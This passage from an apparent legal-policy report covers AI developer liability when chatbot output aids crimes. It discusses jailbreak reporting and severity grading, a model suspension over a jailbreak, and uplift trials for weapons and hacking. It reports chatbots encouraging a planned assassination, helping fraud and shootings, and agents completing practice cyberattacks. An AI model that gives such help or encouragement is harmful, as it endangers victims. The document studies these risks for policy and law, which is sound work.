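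Companies may have a legal reason for not replying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from documenting risks, because injured people might later use the records to prove negligence. A court that looked only at a company's records would therefore favor companies that documented the least. It makes more sense to also consider whether a company gave outsiders a working way to warn it.

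Some developers also exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI isn't a member. A member would find it hard to claim ignorance of a jailbreak that had circulated there before a crime, though outsiders rarely learn what the members have shared.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them consistently, notify every affected company at once and publish how long repairs took. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at an American research institute, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC. If companies cooperate, assessors could eventually compare repair times, which they now get mostly from the companies themselves.

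### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from None to Critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores four things and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available.
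- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak.

If the capability gain is zero, the grader rates the jailbreak None and stops. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum rating, which the grader may raise, for example if no repair is likely soon, but may not lower.

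Suppose a hobbyist spends months finding a prompt that makes a chatbot write attack code for one common type of website flaw. The prompt works on the first try, but only about half the code runs, and it takes some expertise to tell which half. The hobbyist tells only the developer. The capability gain is modest because an attacker still needs some expertise. Breadth is moderate because many websites have the flaw, but the prompt doesn't work for other types. The jailbreak is easy to use but very hard to obtain. A fair overall grade would be Low, or perhaps Medium.

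If someone then posts the prompt online, the discoverability score rises to its maximum and Medium becomes the more natural grade. If a free model can write the same code without a jailbreak a year later, the capability gain drops to zero and the grade falls to None, even though the original chatbot hasn't changed. An assessor therefore has to grade a jailbreak as of the date of the crime.

Measuring gain this way makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it gives companies a questionable advantage when the issue is fault. If several weaker chatbots share a vulnerability, each developer can argue that its own jailbreak added little because the others would have helped just as much. Under the Minimal Standard, by contrast, a rival's good safeguards count against a developer. A company could fail that standard badly and still give most of its jailbreaks a low grade.

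The highest score for capability gain also requires expert-level output, or output that speeds up experts considerably. But most people who worry about violent crime are thinking of an isolated beginner who becomes somewhat more competent. Anthropic designed the scale for hacking, and applying it to a shooting would understate that danger.

The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own framework in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws, and says it considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared framework would make it harder for a company to call a jailbreak minor by its own definition. It wouldn't settle who does the grading, which is now usually done by the developer, the company with the most to lose from a high grade.

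### The Fable 5 episode

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June 2026 because of a disagreement over one jailbreak. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then reported the jailbreak, which bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

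On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order barring it from giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone.

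It is hard to tell how serious the government thought the jailbreak was. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written soon afterwards, points out that officials had published neither the order nor their reasons. It says the legal basis was probably the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power for sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but never so broadly. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security without giving specifics, and officials told the company that they had acted because of a method of bypassing the safeguards. The order shut out every foreigner, which suggests that officials considered the danger grave, or at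 least that they were unwilling to wait to find out whether it was.

Anthropic, by contrast, described the jailbreak as narrow and objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new models. In its defence, it later cited weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the Amazon report's demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Under the draft scale that Anthropic wrote in response to the episode, the capability gain would be roughly zero and the jailbreak would rate None.

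These tests are good evidence that the reported outputs were not exceptional. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because an attacker might have used it to request something only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and the government hasn't published anything that would let outsiders check this.

Politics also complicates the assessment. The administration and Anthropic had been in dispute since February over the military's use of the company's models, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. Others blamed Anthropic. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

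Over the following two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company of "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as a reason to withdraw the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome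 as a fragile truce.

Neither the order nor its removal reliably shows whether the original safeguards were adequate. The response was fast. The public could use the vulnerable version for only about three days, and a working fix existed within 18 days of the order. But Anthropic's best product was offline, and few companies will ever have as strong a reason to hurry, so the same speed may be too much to expect after an ordinary report.

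FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the new classifier was in place, so the model's zero on the leaderboard doesn't show how the version released on 9 June would have performed.

### What monitoring, bans and police reports show about knowledge

Jailbreak reports are evidence that a company knew its chatbot had a weakness, which is different from knowing that a particular user was dangerous. A company can know either without knowing the other. If a crime involved the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI, his dated email would show that the company had received a warning, and investigators would want to find out who read it. The email would not be evidence that the company knew anything about the criminal.

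A company's knowledge about a user builds up in stages. An automated flag shows only that software detected something, and most flags may be false. Once an employee has read the conversation, someone at the company knows what it contains. A ban goes further because it shows that the company made a decision, though a ban for spam doesn't show that anyone expected violence. If the ban was for violent content, the company took that content seriously but may have judged it to be a disturbing fantasy. A written recommendation to call the police is the strongest evidence of the four because it shows that at least one employee thought a real person might be in danger.

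In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had reached the third stage when it banned the shooter's first account, and the plaintiffs allege that it had also reached the fourth.

OpenAI's defence, that it saw no credible and imminent planning, depends on a threshold for police reports that the company set for itself. Someone eight months from an attack may be serious and still have no date, target or weapon, so a rule that requires imminence will tend to miss people who plan slowly. An early visit from the police or a doctor might also do the most good for those people.

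There are still good reasons for a narrow rule on police referrals. Many people write about violence because they are angry, ill or working on a novel, and a police visit can be frightening or even dangerous for them. If users expected a chatbot company to report dark thoughts, some would stop confiding them to anyone. The police also have limited time. Suppose reviewers refer 1,000 accounts a year and 5 belong to people who would have gone on to attack someone. Halving the standard of proof might bring in another 5,000 referrals but only one or two more attackers, leaving officers to find 6 or 7 dangerous people among 6,000. Whether a looser rule saves lives depends on the real figures, which only the companies could supply.

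One possible compromise is to require that a threat be credible but not that it be imminent. A company could then report someone who has named a school and described getting a gun, even if no attack seems near, but not someone who merely writes violent stories. OpenAI's revised rules, under which it would now refer the banned account, seem to move in this direction. The change shows that a broader rule was workable by early 2026. It is weaker evidence that the original decision was careless, because the company made the change knowing what had happened.

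A ban can also reduce what a company knows. The user may open a new account or go to a competitor, and reviewers then lose sight of someone they had been watching. This hardly matters for spam, but a company that closes an account over scenarios of gun violence has good reason to watch for the user's return. An assessor in the Tumbler Ridge case should therefore find out what OpenAI did to detect the shooter's return, and whether those checks would normally catch someone who made little effort to hide.

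Reporting a user to the police may not prevent a crime either. The police in Tumbler Ridge had dealt with the shooter before, and nobody can be sure what one more warning would have changed. But that uncertainty doesn't affect what OpenAI's employees knew in June 2025.

A company that monitors very little will have few records of what its employees knew, and it can truthfully say that it didn't know about a user. A company that employs reviewers and keeps records may look worse in court. Ignorance should therefore count in a developer's favour only if its monitoring was reasonable for the number of users it had and the dangers it had already seen.

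## Judging whether the output made a difference to the crime

A developer can have weak safeguards and ignore warnings without being liable for a particular crime, because the crime might have happened without the chatbot. An assessor therefore has to find out whether the chatbot's help made a difference. If it did, a court must still decide whether that help legally counts as a cause of the victim's harm. A developer's argument that the user committed the crime concerns this legal question and doesn't establish whether the user could have done it alone.

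### How researchers measure uplift

To measure uplift, researchers give the same task to two groups of people, usually assigned at random. One group can use a chatbot and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. If 30 per cent of the first group succeed and 20 per cent of the second, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers need the second group to tell how many people would have succeeded without the chatbot.

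Researchers define uplift differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, an American research organisation, counts any increase in human performance as uplift, while the UK AI Security Institute looks at how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. A court that hears an uplift figure should ask what the study's participants did.

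It is also hard to keep the internet-only group away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines increasingly include AI answers and that participants may use a chatbot at home. Either would make the measured uplift too small.

### Trials on biological and other weapons

Chatbots help beginners a great deal with written biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments problems from eight test sets. Those who could use several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants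 reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

Much of this advantage disappeared in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 beginners had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The researchers had the chatbots' safety classifiers switched off, so the classifiers can't explain the result.

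The chatbots helped people get further. The chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

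According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone attackers mainly gain information and troubleshooting help but still lack expertise and practical skill. This fits the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they may get more use out of the same answers.

Newer models can also help trained people more. In a test reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The 12 who used a version of the model built not to refuse made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18. They did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

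A trial by Amazon comes closer to terrorist use. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts and gave them an invented attacker's life story, budget and target. The participants planned chemical, biological or radiological attacks, or the smuggling of nuclear material, with an unreleased model or with only a search engine. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Gupta and colleagues called uplift material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Uplift met this test only for radiological plans, and after Amazon added safeguards to the model, it did not meet the test in any domain.

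Reviewers rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69 per cent of the chemical plans, yet there was no material uplift in chemistry. A plaintiff therefore can't prove that an answer helped a crime just by showing that it was expert-level. This evidence is limited, though, because nobody carried out the plans, and volunteers playing terrorists may give up sooner than real ones.

### Trials on computer crime

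In computer crime, a chatbot can write the working tool itself, which leaves the user less to do to complete the offence. The evidence in this area has also changed faster. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND trial for the UK institute in which 157 people attempted three practice attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. AI mostly made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it. The largest gain was on the easiest attack, where the completion rate rose by 18 percentage points for beginners and 5 for people with technical skills. Half of the AI users met refusals, which slowed them down.

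RAND researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two models available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each of them in under an hour and for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. An expert witness who relied on the first trial to assess a crime from the summer of 2026 would therefore badly underestimate what the chatbot could contribute. The evidence has to cover the model used in the crime, as it was at the time.

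In *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues paired 40 people by experience and gave them eight hours to break into a practice network. One person in each pair could use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. The AI users scored 65.95 on average and the others 26.75. Thirteen of the 20 AI users found weaknesses in the internal part of the network, compared with three of the others. But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, and the AI never reached the internal network when it worked alone. A very skilled attacker may have little need of a chatbot that would be decisive for an average one.

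### From a group average to one offender

A trial compares groups, whereas a court has to decide about one person. Suppose a share *p* of people succeed with the chatbot and a smaller share *q* succeed without it. If the chatbot never causes anyone to fail who would have succeeded alone, the share of successful users who owe their success to it is:

(p − q) / p

In the trial by Yu and colleagues, this fraction is (65 − 15) / 65, or about 77 per cent, for reaching the internal network. If we knew nothing else about a successful AI user, we should think it more likely than not that the AI made the difference. The pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues is only about 30 per cent, below what a civil plaintiff has to prove, and the plausible range runs from zero to 62 per cent. Some American courts have reasoned this way about drugs and toxic chemicals, treating a product as the more likely explanation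 for an illness once it more than doubles the risk.

A real offender may be quite unlike the volunteers in a study, so evidence about that person should count for more than a group average. If the offender failed five times alone and then succeeded on the first attempt with a chatbot, that suggests the chatbot made a difference.

Most uplift trials compare people who have a chatbot with people who have none. In a lawsuit over poor safeguards, the better comparison is usually to the same chatbot with good safeguards. That version would have refused the dangerous request but still helped with everything else, and the user might have found another way to ask. Uplift figures can therefore overstate the difference the missing safeguard made.

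### How much a jailbreak spoils the answer

A developer may argue that a jailbroken answer was too poor to be of much use. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured this loss of quality, called the jailbreak tax, by giving Claude models five sets of science questions with and without each of 28 jailbreaks. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6, when set to think for as long as possible, lost only 7.7 per cent (7.1 points). The strongest jailbreak the researchers tested barely reduced the quality of the answers.

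Ciphers caused much of the loss in accuracy. Role-play and other methods that leave the request readable reduced accuracy by less than a tenth on average for every model above Haiku. Simple false stories, like those in the known hacking cases, therefore do little to make the answer worse. This means the argument that the output was too poor to make a difference is weakest for the jailbreaks that ordinary criminals are most likely to use.

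The multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for real harm, because picking the right option is easier than writing instructions that work. The models lost more on questions that needed reasoning, and the average loss was 40 per cent in a preliminary test of a longer task that the model had to carry out itself. Small losses also build up over a long task. If a model gets each step of a ten-step plan right 90 per cent of the time, it gets the whole plan right about 35 per cent of the time. A 7.7 per cent loss at every step would reduce that to 16 per cent.

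Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of wording the questions for each jailbreak and kept the best result, so a less careful user would probably get worse results. But these averages matter little once investigators have the chatbot's actual answer, because they can ask a specialist whether it would have worked.

### Whether the information was a web search away

Developers often reply that the chatbot only repeated public information, as OpenAI did after the Las Vegas explosion. This is a good argument if the user could have found the same information in a few minutes and understood it. It is weaker if the information was public but scattered across forty technical papers. Causation depends on whether this user would have found and used the information without the chatbot, and their browser history may be evidence of that.

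Even when every fact is public, a chatbot can select the ones that matter. Specialists in chemical weapons who tested Claude Mythos 5 for Anthropic's June 2026 system card thought it especially useful for choosing among candidate substances and for planning aspects of an attack that a scientist might overlook. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from disease, pairs of people using the model wrote plans in 16 hours that graders thought would otherwise have taken 72.5 working days on average. No team did the work without AI to test that estimate, but a saving that large could determine whether someone finishes a project at all.

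A chatbot can also tailor its answer to the user's materials, budget and mistakes. Aguirre and colleagues suspect that the AI helped beginners mostly at the start of an attack, by giving them basic skills and the motivation to continue. A web page can teach the same skills, but the reader can't describe a new problem to it and get an answer.

This ability to correct errors is probably the hardest part to replace with a search, although chatbots also introduce errors. The testers of Mythos 5 credited it with fixes for known points of failure in chemical work, but they also found arithmetic mistakes and invented quantities that the model presented as confidently as real ones. An expert can check such numbers, but a beginner may rely on them and fail, so these errors may even have prevented some crimes.

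Encouragement is a different kind of help, and the trials described here barely measure it because their participants had already agreed to do the task. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika companion chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for the crime. A search engine would not have encouraged him, though Chail was mentally ill and already had the plan before he told the chatbot about it.

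English criminal law sets a low bar for encouragement between humans. Krook cites a 1997 appeal ruling in which the court gave the example of a husband who answers "oh goody" when someone tells him they intend to kill his wife. That answer is enough to count as encouragement. A civil plaintiff normally also has to show that the encouragement contributed to the injury.

The developer may compare its chatbot's output with what other chatbots provide, instead of with what is on the web. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this comparison to judge the added risk of releasing a new model, Beam. Twenty beginners had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half with Beam and half with Kimi K3. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't show how much more either model helped than a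 web search would have. It was also too small to detect a modest difference between the two models.

If every developer could escape liability by naming a rival that would have given the same help, a victim might have nobody to sue. A court would probably want evidence that the user would have switched, such as an active account with the rival. OpenAI has some evidence of this kind in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the shooter wrote that she would use another AI model.

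### When help counts as a cause

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, in which they ask whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had not been at fault. The test applies to the particular injury rather than to the crime in general. If a chatbot told an attacker when a building would be busiest, he might still have attacked without that information but hurt fewer people. The developer's fault could then be a but-for cause of some of the injuries but not others.

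The but-for test gives strange results when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In the textbook example, two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each person who started a fire could say that the house would have burned anyway, and the owner would recover nothing. To avoid this, some courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. A similar problem might arise if an attacker got the same complete instructions from two chatbots and used both. It would not arise if he used only one chatbot and merely could have used another.

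Courts use the vague phrase "substantial factor" in different ways. California's standard jury instructions exclude remote or trivial factors, and usually also exclude conduct without which the same harm would have occurred. Under those instructions, a plaintiff who fails this but-for test ordinarily can't prove causation by arguing that the chatbot's help was substantial.

### When the user's crime breaks the chain

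Every harm has countless but-for causes, including the birth of the offender's grandparents. The law therefore also requires a proximate cause, meaning one connected closely enough to the harm to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. Courts mostly ask whether harm of this general kind was foreseeable.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) points out that foreseeability is hard to apply to AI, because a developer can't predict which wrong answer a model will give to a new prompt. Some scholars reply that foreseeing the type of failure is enough. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide fault between the user and the developer.

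A user's deliberate crime is the most likely superseding cause. Courts have traditionally treated a free and informed choice to hurt someone as the real cause of the harm, and most people needn't expect others to commit crimes. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is a but-for cause of a stabbing with it, but the shop ordinarily isn't liable. Other events between the chatbot's answer and the crime, such as months of preparation or help from other people, make it easier to argue that the answer didn't legally cause the harm.

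Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, another person's crime can relieve a careless defendant of liability, but not if the likelihood of that crime was what made the conduct careless. A security company that leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because it was hired to keep burglars out. A victim can make the same argument about a chatbot. Developers train models to refuse help with attacks because some users will carry them out, so an attack is the risk the safeguard was meant to prevent.

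However, the crime has to be of the kind the safeguard was meant to prevent. The failure of a chemical weapons classifier is little evidence of the developer's responsibility for a burglary. A developer can also object that it adopted the safeguard voluntarily, and that courts would discourage caution if every safeguard created a legal duty. That objection concerns duty more than causation. If the developer had no duty to guard against the crime, the exception does not apply.

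The developer can also argue that the user acted deliberately twice, first in defeating the safeguard and then in committing the crime. The strength of this argument depends on how hard the safeguard was to defeat.

### One fraud in two versions

Imagine that Carl, a swindler, cheats a small building firm out of $60,000 by posing as one of its suppliers. He gets past a chatbot's refusal to help by claiming that he trains bank staff. The developer had trained the chatbot to refuse help with fraud, but didn't use a classifier that its rivals used and that would have stopped him.

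In the first version, the chatbot gave Carl a general description of this kind of fraud, much like the warnings that banks publish, and he wrote the messages himself. His browser history shows that he had read two such warnings the week before, so he would almost certainly have sent the same messages if the chatbot had refused. The firm's claim therefore fails the but-for test. It also fails the substantial-factor test, because the chatbot's description only repeated what Carl already knew. The court doesn't need to consider whether his crime broke the chain of causation.

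In the second version, Carl had already tried to cheat four other firms with messages of his own, and none of them paid. This time he gave the chatbot some of the supplier's real letters. It wrote messages in the same style, corrected a mistake that would have given him away and drafted replies when the firm's bookkeeper became suspicious. Even if one in ten of Carl's own attempts would have succeeded, it is far more likely than not that this firm would have kept its money without the chatbot's help. The developer's best answer on the facts would be evidence that Carl also used a rival chatbot that would have done the same work.

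The developer would call Carl's choice to commit the fraud a superseding cause. But it had trained its chatbot to refuse such requests because people might use the answers to steal, and the firm lost its money in just that way. Carl's false story was also an obvious trick. A court could reasonably find that the chain of causation was unbroken, if the developer owed the firm a duty to protect it from a purely financial loss. If the bookkeeper carelessly failed to phone the real supplier, most American courts would reduce the firm's compensation, but they wouldn't necessarily excuse the developer.

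## Suing the developer for negligence or a defective product

A victim who can prove that a chatbot's output contributed to a crime still needs a legal claim that covers the facts. Suppose a man in the United States jailbreaks a chatbot, gets its help building a bomb, and injures Nora, a passer-by, when he sets it off. Nora has never used the chatbot or dealt with its developer. She can sue the developer for negligence, for a defective product, or for both.

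### Whether a developer owes strangers a duty of care

American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from criminals, so someone who overhears a threat in a café doesn't have to tell anyone. But people who help create a danger usually have to take care, even if the harm also depends on someone else's misconduct. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who caught up with a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. California's highest court upheld a verdict against the station.

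Nora's best argument is therefore that the chatbot created part of the danger by answering. If she argues instead that the developer failed to call the police, she needs an exception to the general rule. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the same court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take steps to protect that person.

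In the Tumbler Ridge suits, Bot Mutiny reports, OpenAI told the court that it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. Some differences favour OpenAI, since a therapist has a limited number of patients and is trained to judge them, whereas ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI employees had read this user's flagged conversations and banned her account, so they had already considered her individually. The requirement of an identifiable victim may be the harder obstacle for the plaintiffs, unless the logs show that she had named a person or a school.

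The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it began reviewing accounts and referring some to the police. A person who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, but usually only if the carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the protection. Reliance would probably be hard to show, because few people in Tumbler Ridge are likely to have known that OpenAI reviewed accounts.

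Florida's courts start by asking more broadly whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable zone of risk. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the Florida State University shooting, is suing OpenAI in Florida. Her complaint, quoted by CyberScoop, alleges that the accused man's questions, taken together, gave reason to fear an attack, possibly at his own university. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans. That is a good answer to the claim that it should have warned someone about him, but a weaker one to the claim that ChatGPT should have handled such questions differently, because a company can foresee that some users will plan shootings without knowing which ones.

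Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (2025) that a company should be liable when its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable. The rule is attractive because it holds a company to the same standard whether the advice comes from a person or a machine. It would not always help victims, though. A gun shop assistant who explained a shotgun's safety catch to a calm customer would probably not be liable for what the customer did next. An assistant who had also spent weeks listening to the customer talk about suicide and school shooters would be much more likely to be liable. The result therefore depends on whether the law treats the chatbot as someone who remembers the earlier conversations.

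Another problem is that courts often refuse to let victims recover purely financial losses in negligence from a defendant they had no dealings with, because one careless act can cost a great many people money. The rule doesn't affect Nora, who has physical injuries, but it could defeat a claim by a company that paid a ransom after a hacking attack.

### Weighing a safeguard against the risk

If the developer owed Nora a duty, she must also prove that it took too little care. Many American courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it would remove, an approach that Judge Learned Hand put into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

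B < P × L

Few safeguards eliminate a danger, so P should be the amount by which the safeguard would reduce the probability of harm. For example, misuse of a chatbot might have a 4 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm, and a proposed safeguard might cost $40 million a year.

| Yearly chance of harm with the safeguard | Expected harm avoided each year | Cost each year |
|---|---|---|
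| 1% | 3% × $2 billion = $60 million | $40 million |
| 3% | 1% × $2 billion = $20 million | $40 million |

A developer that left out the first safeguard would be careless, because it would have saved $40 million by exposing other people to $60 million of expected harm. Leaving out the second would be reasonable. The safeguard's cost equals its benefit if it cuts the chance of harm to 2 per cent.

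The burden of a safeguard includes the help users lose as well as the developer's own spending. If the better safeguard also refused so many harmless requests that users lost $25 million worth of help each year, its burden would rise to $65 million and it would no longer be worth having. Over-refusal therefore matters in court, and a developer's case weakens when a rival shows that it can block dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones.

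The value of a safeguard also depends on the others already in place. If a cheap account check had already cut the chance of harm from 4 to 1.5 per cent, the $40 million safeguard would cut it only from 1.5 to 1 per cent and avoid $10 million of expected harm. A plaintiff therefore needs to identify a precaution that was worth adding to those the developer already had, rather than list every precaution it could have taken and treat each omission as careless.

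Nobody knows the real probabilities. A jailbreak test can show how often a safeguard fails, but not how many users would build a bomb. Judges usually just tell juries to consider the likelihood and seriousness of the harm and the difficulty of preventing it. The calculation is still useful because it shows which facts the two sides need to prove. It has to use the risk as it appeared before the attack, because almost any precaution looks worthwhile afterward.

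Industry practice can help fill the gap. If most rivals use a classifier, a jury can infer that the burden of using one is manageable. But a company can't defend itself merely by showing that its rivals were equally lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios that would have warned their crews of a storm, although few tugs carried them. This principle matters most for violence, because no developer has a classifier for it comparable to the ones for weapons of mass harm.

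### Whether a chatbot is a product

A product liability claim can succeed without proof that the developer was careless, and in most states bystanders as well as customers can bring one. Nora must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. Products are traditionally physical objects, but courts sometimes include other things that companies distribute in a similar way.

The main precedent against a plaintiff suing the developer is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to do what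 its maker designed it to do.

A chatbot has features of both the encyclopedia and the chart, and a federal judge in Florida treated them separately in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself had sued the maker of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with different personalities. The judge let her product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could test that distinction.

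Nora should therefore describe the defect as a missing classifier or a failure to consider earlier messages. The developer will reply that her complaint is really about information, because the bomb instructions are what hurt her. According to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*, Joshi's lawyers similarly argue that ChatGPT functions less like a passive online platform than like a consumer product with safety defects.

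### Defects in design and warnings

A product's design is defective if it makes the whole product line unreasonably dangerous, even when each unit works as its maker intended. Many states expect the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced the danger without making the product much less useful or much more expensive.

A rival's classifier is promising evidence of an alternative design, but Nora has to show that it would have stopped this attacker. She could ask an expert to run the attacker's conversation through a version of the chatbot with the classifier added. If the classifier covers only chemical and biological weapons, it is irrelevant to her case, because the attacker asked about a bomb. If it blocks the bomb request but also blocks half of all chemistry homework questions, the developer can argue that no sensible company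 would use it.

Most of the violence suits are pending in Florida and California, which have different rules. Florida's Supreme Court decided in 2015 that plaintiffs don't have to prove an alternative design and can instead show that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California lets plaintiffs use that test or a comparison of risks and benefits. Under the comparison, once a plaintiff shows that the design contributed to the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This could help Nora a great deal, because the developer holds most of the evidence about what it tested and rejected.

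It is hard to say what consumers expect of a chatbot. Many people know that users can trick one into breaking its rules, but they may still expect it not to help someone build a bomb after a single lie, especially if the company advertised it as safe.

Failure-to-warn claims are a poor fit for most crimes. The attacker already knew that bombs were dangerous and wanted one for that reason, while Nora had no contact with the product and would never have seen a warning. Warnings matter more for integrators, the companies that write the system prompts. If a developer knows that its model is easy to jailbreak under some system prompts and doesn't tell them, a victim can argue that the integrator would have added a safeguard if warned.

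Joshi's suit also claims negligent entrustment, Law Commentary reports. People bring this claim against someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend, for example. The lender must have had reason to know that this particular person was likely to be dangerous, so the claim fits better when reviewers had already flagged the user than when nobody at the company had noticed them.

### The case for the developer after a jailbreak

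If the attacker used a jailbreak, the developer can argue that it sold a product with a safeguard that the attacker removed. Doing so broke the terms of use, and the attacker may have lied to the chatbot about who he was. No known method makes a model impossible to jailbreak, so holding the developer liable for any successful jailbreak would effectively make it the insurer of everyone its users attack. Such liability would also encourage companies to refuse useful requests from millions of honest people because a few might be lying.

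American product law has three doctrines that support this position. Misuse covers a use so unusual that the maker had no reason to expect it. Breach of instructions or terms shows that the user knew the maker didn't intend the use. Substantial alteration, which may be the most powerful, protects a maker when someone makes a safe product dangerous by changing it after its sale.

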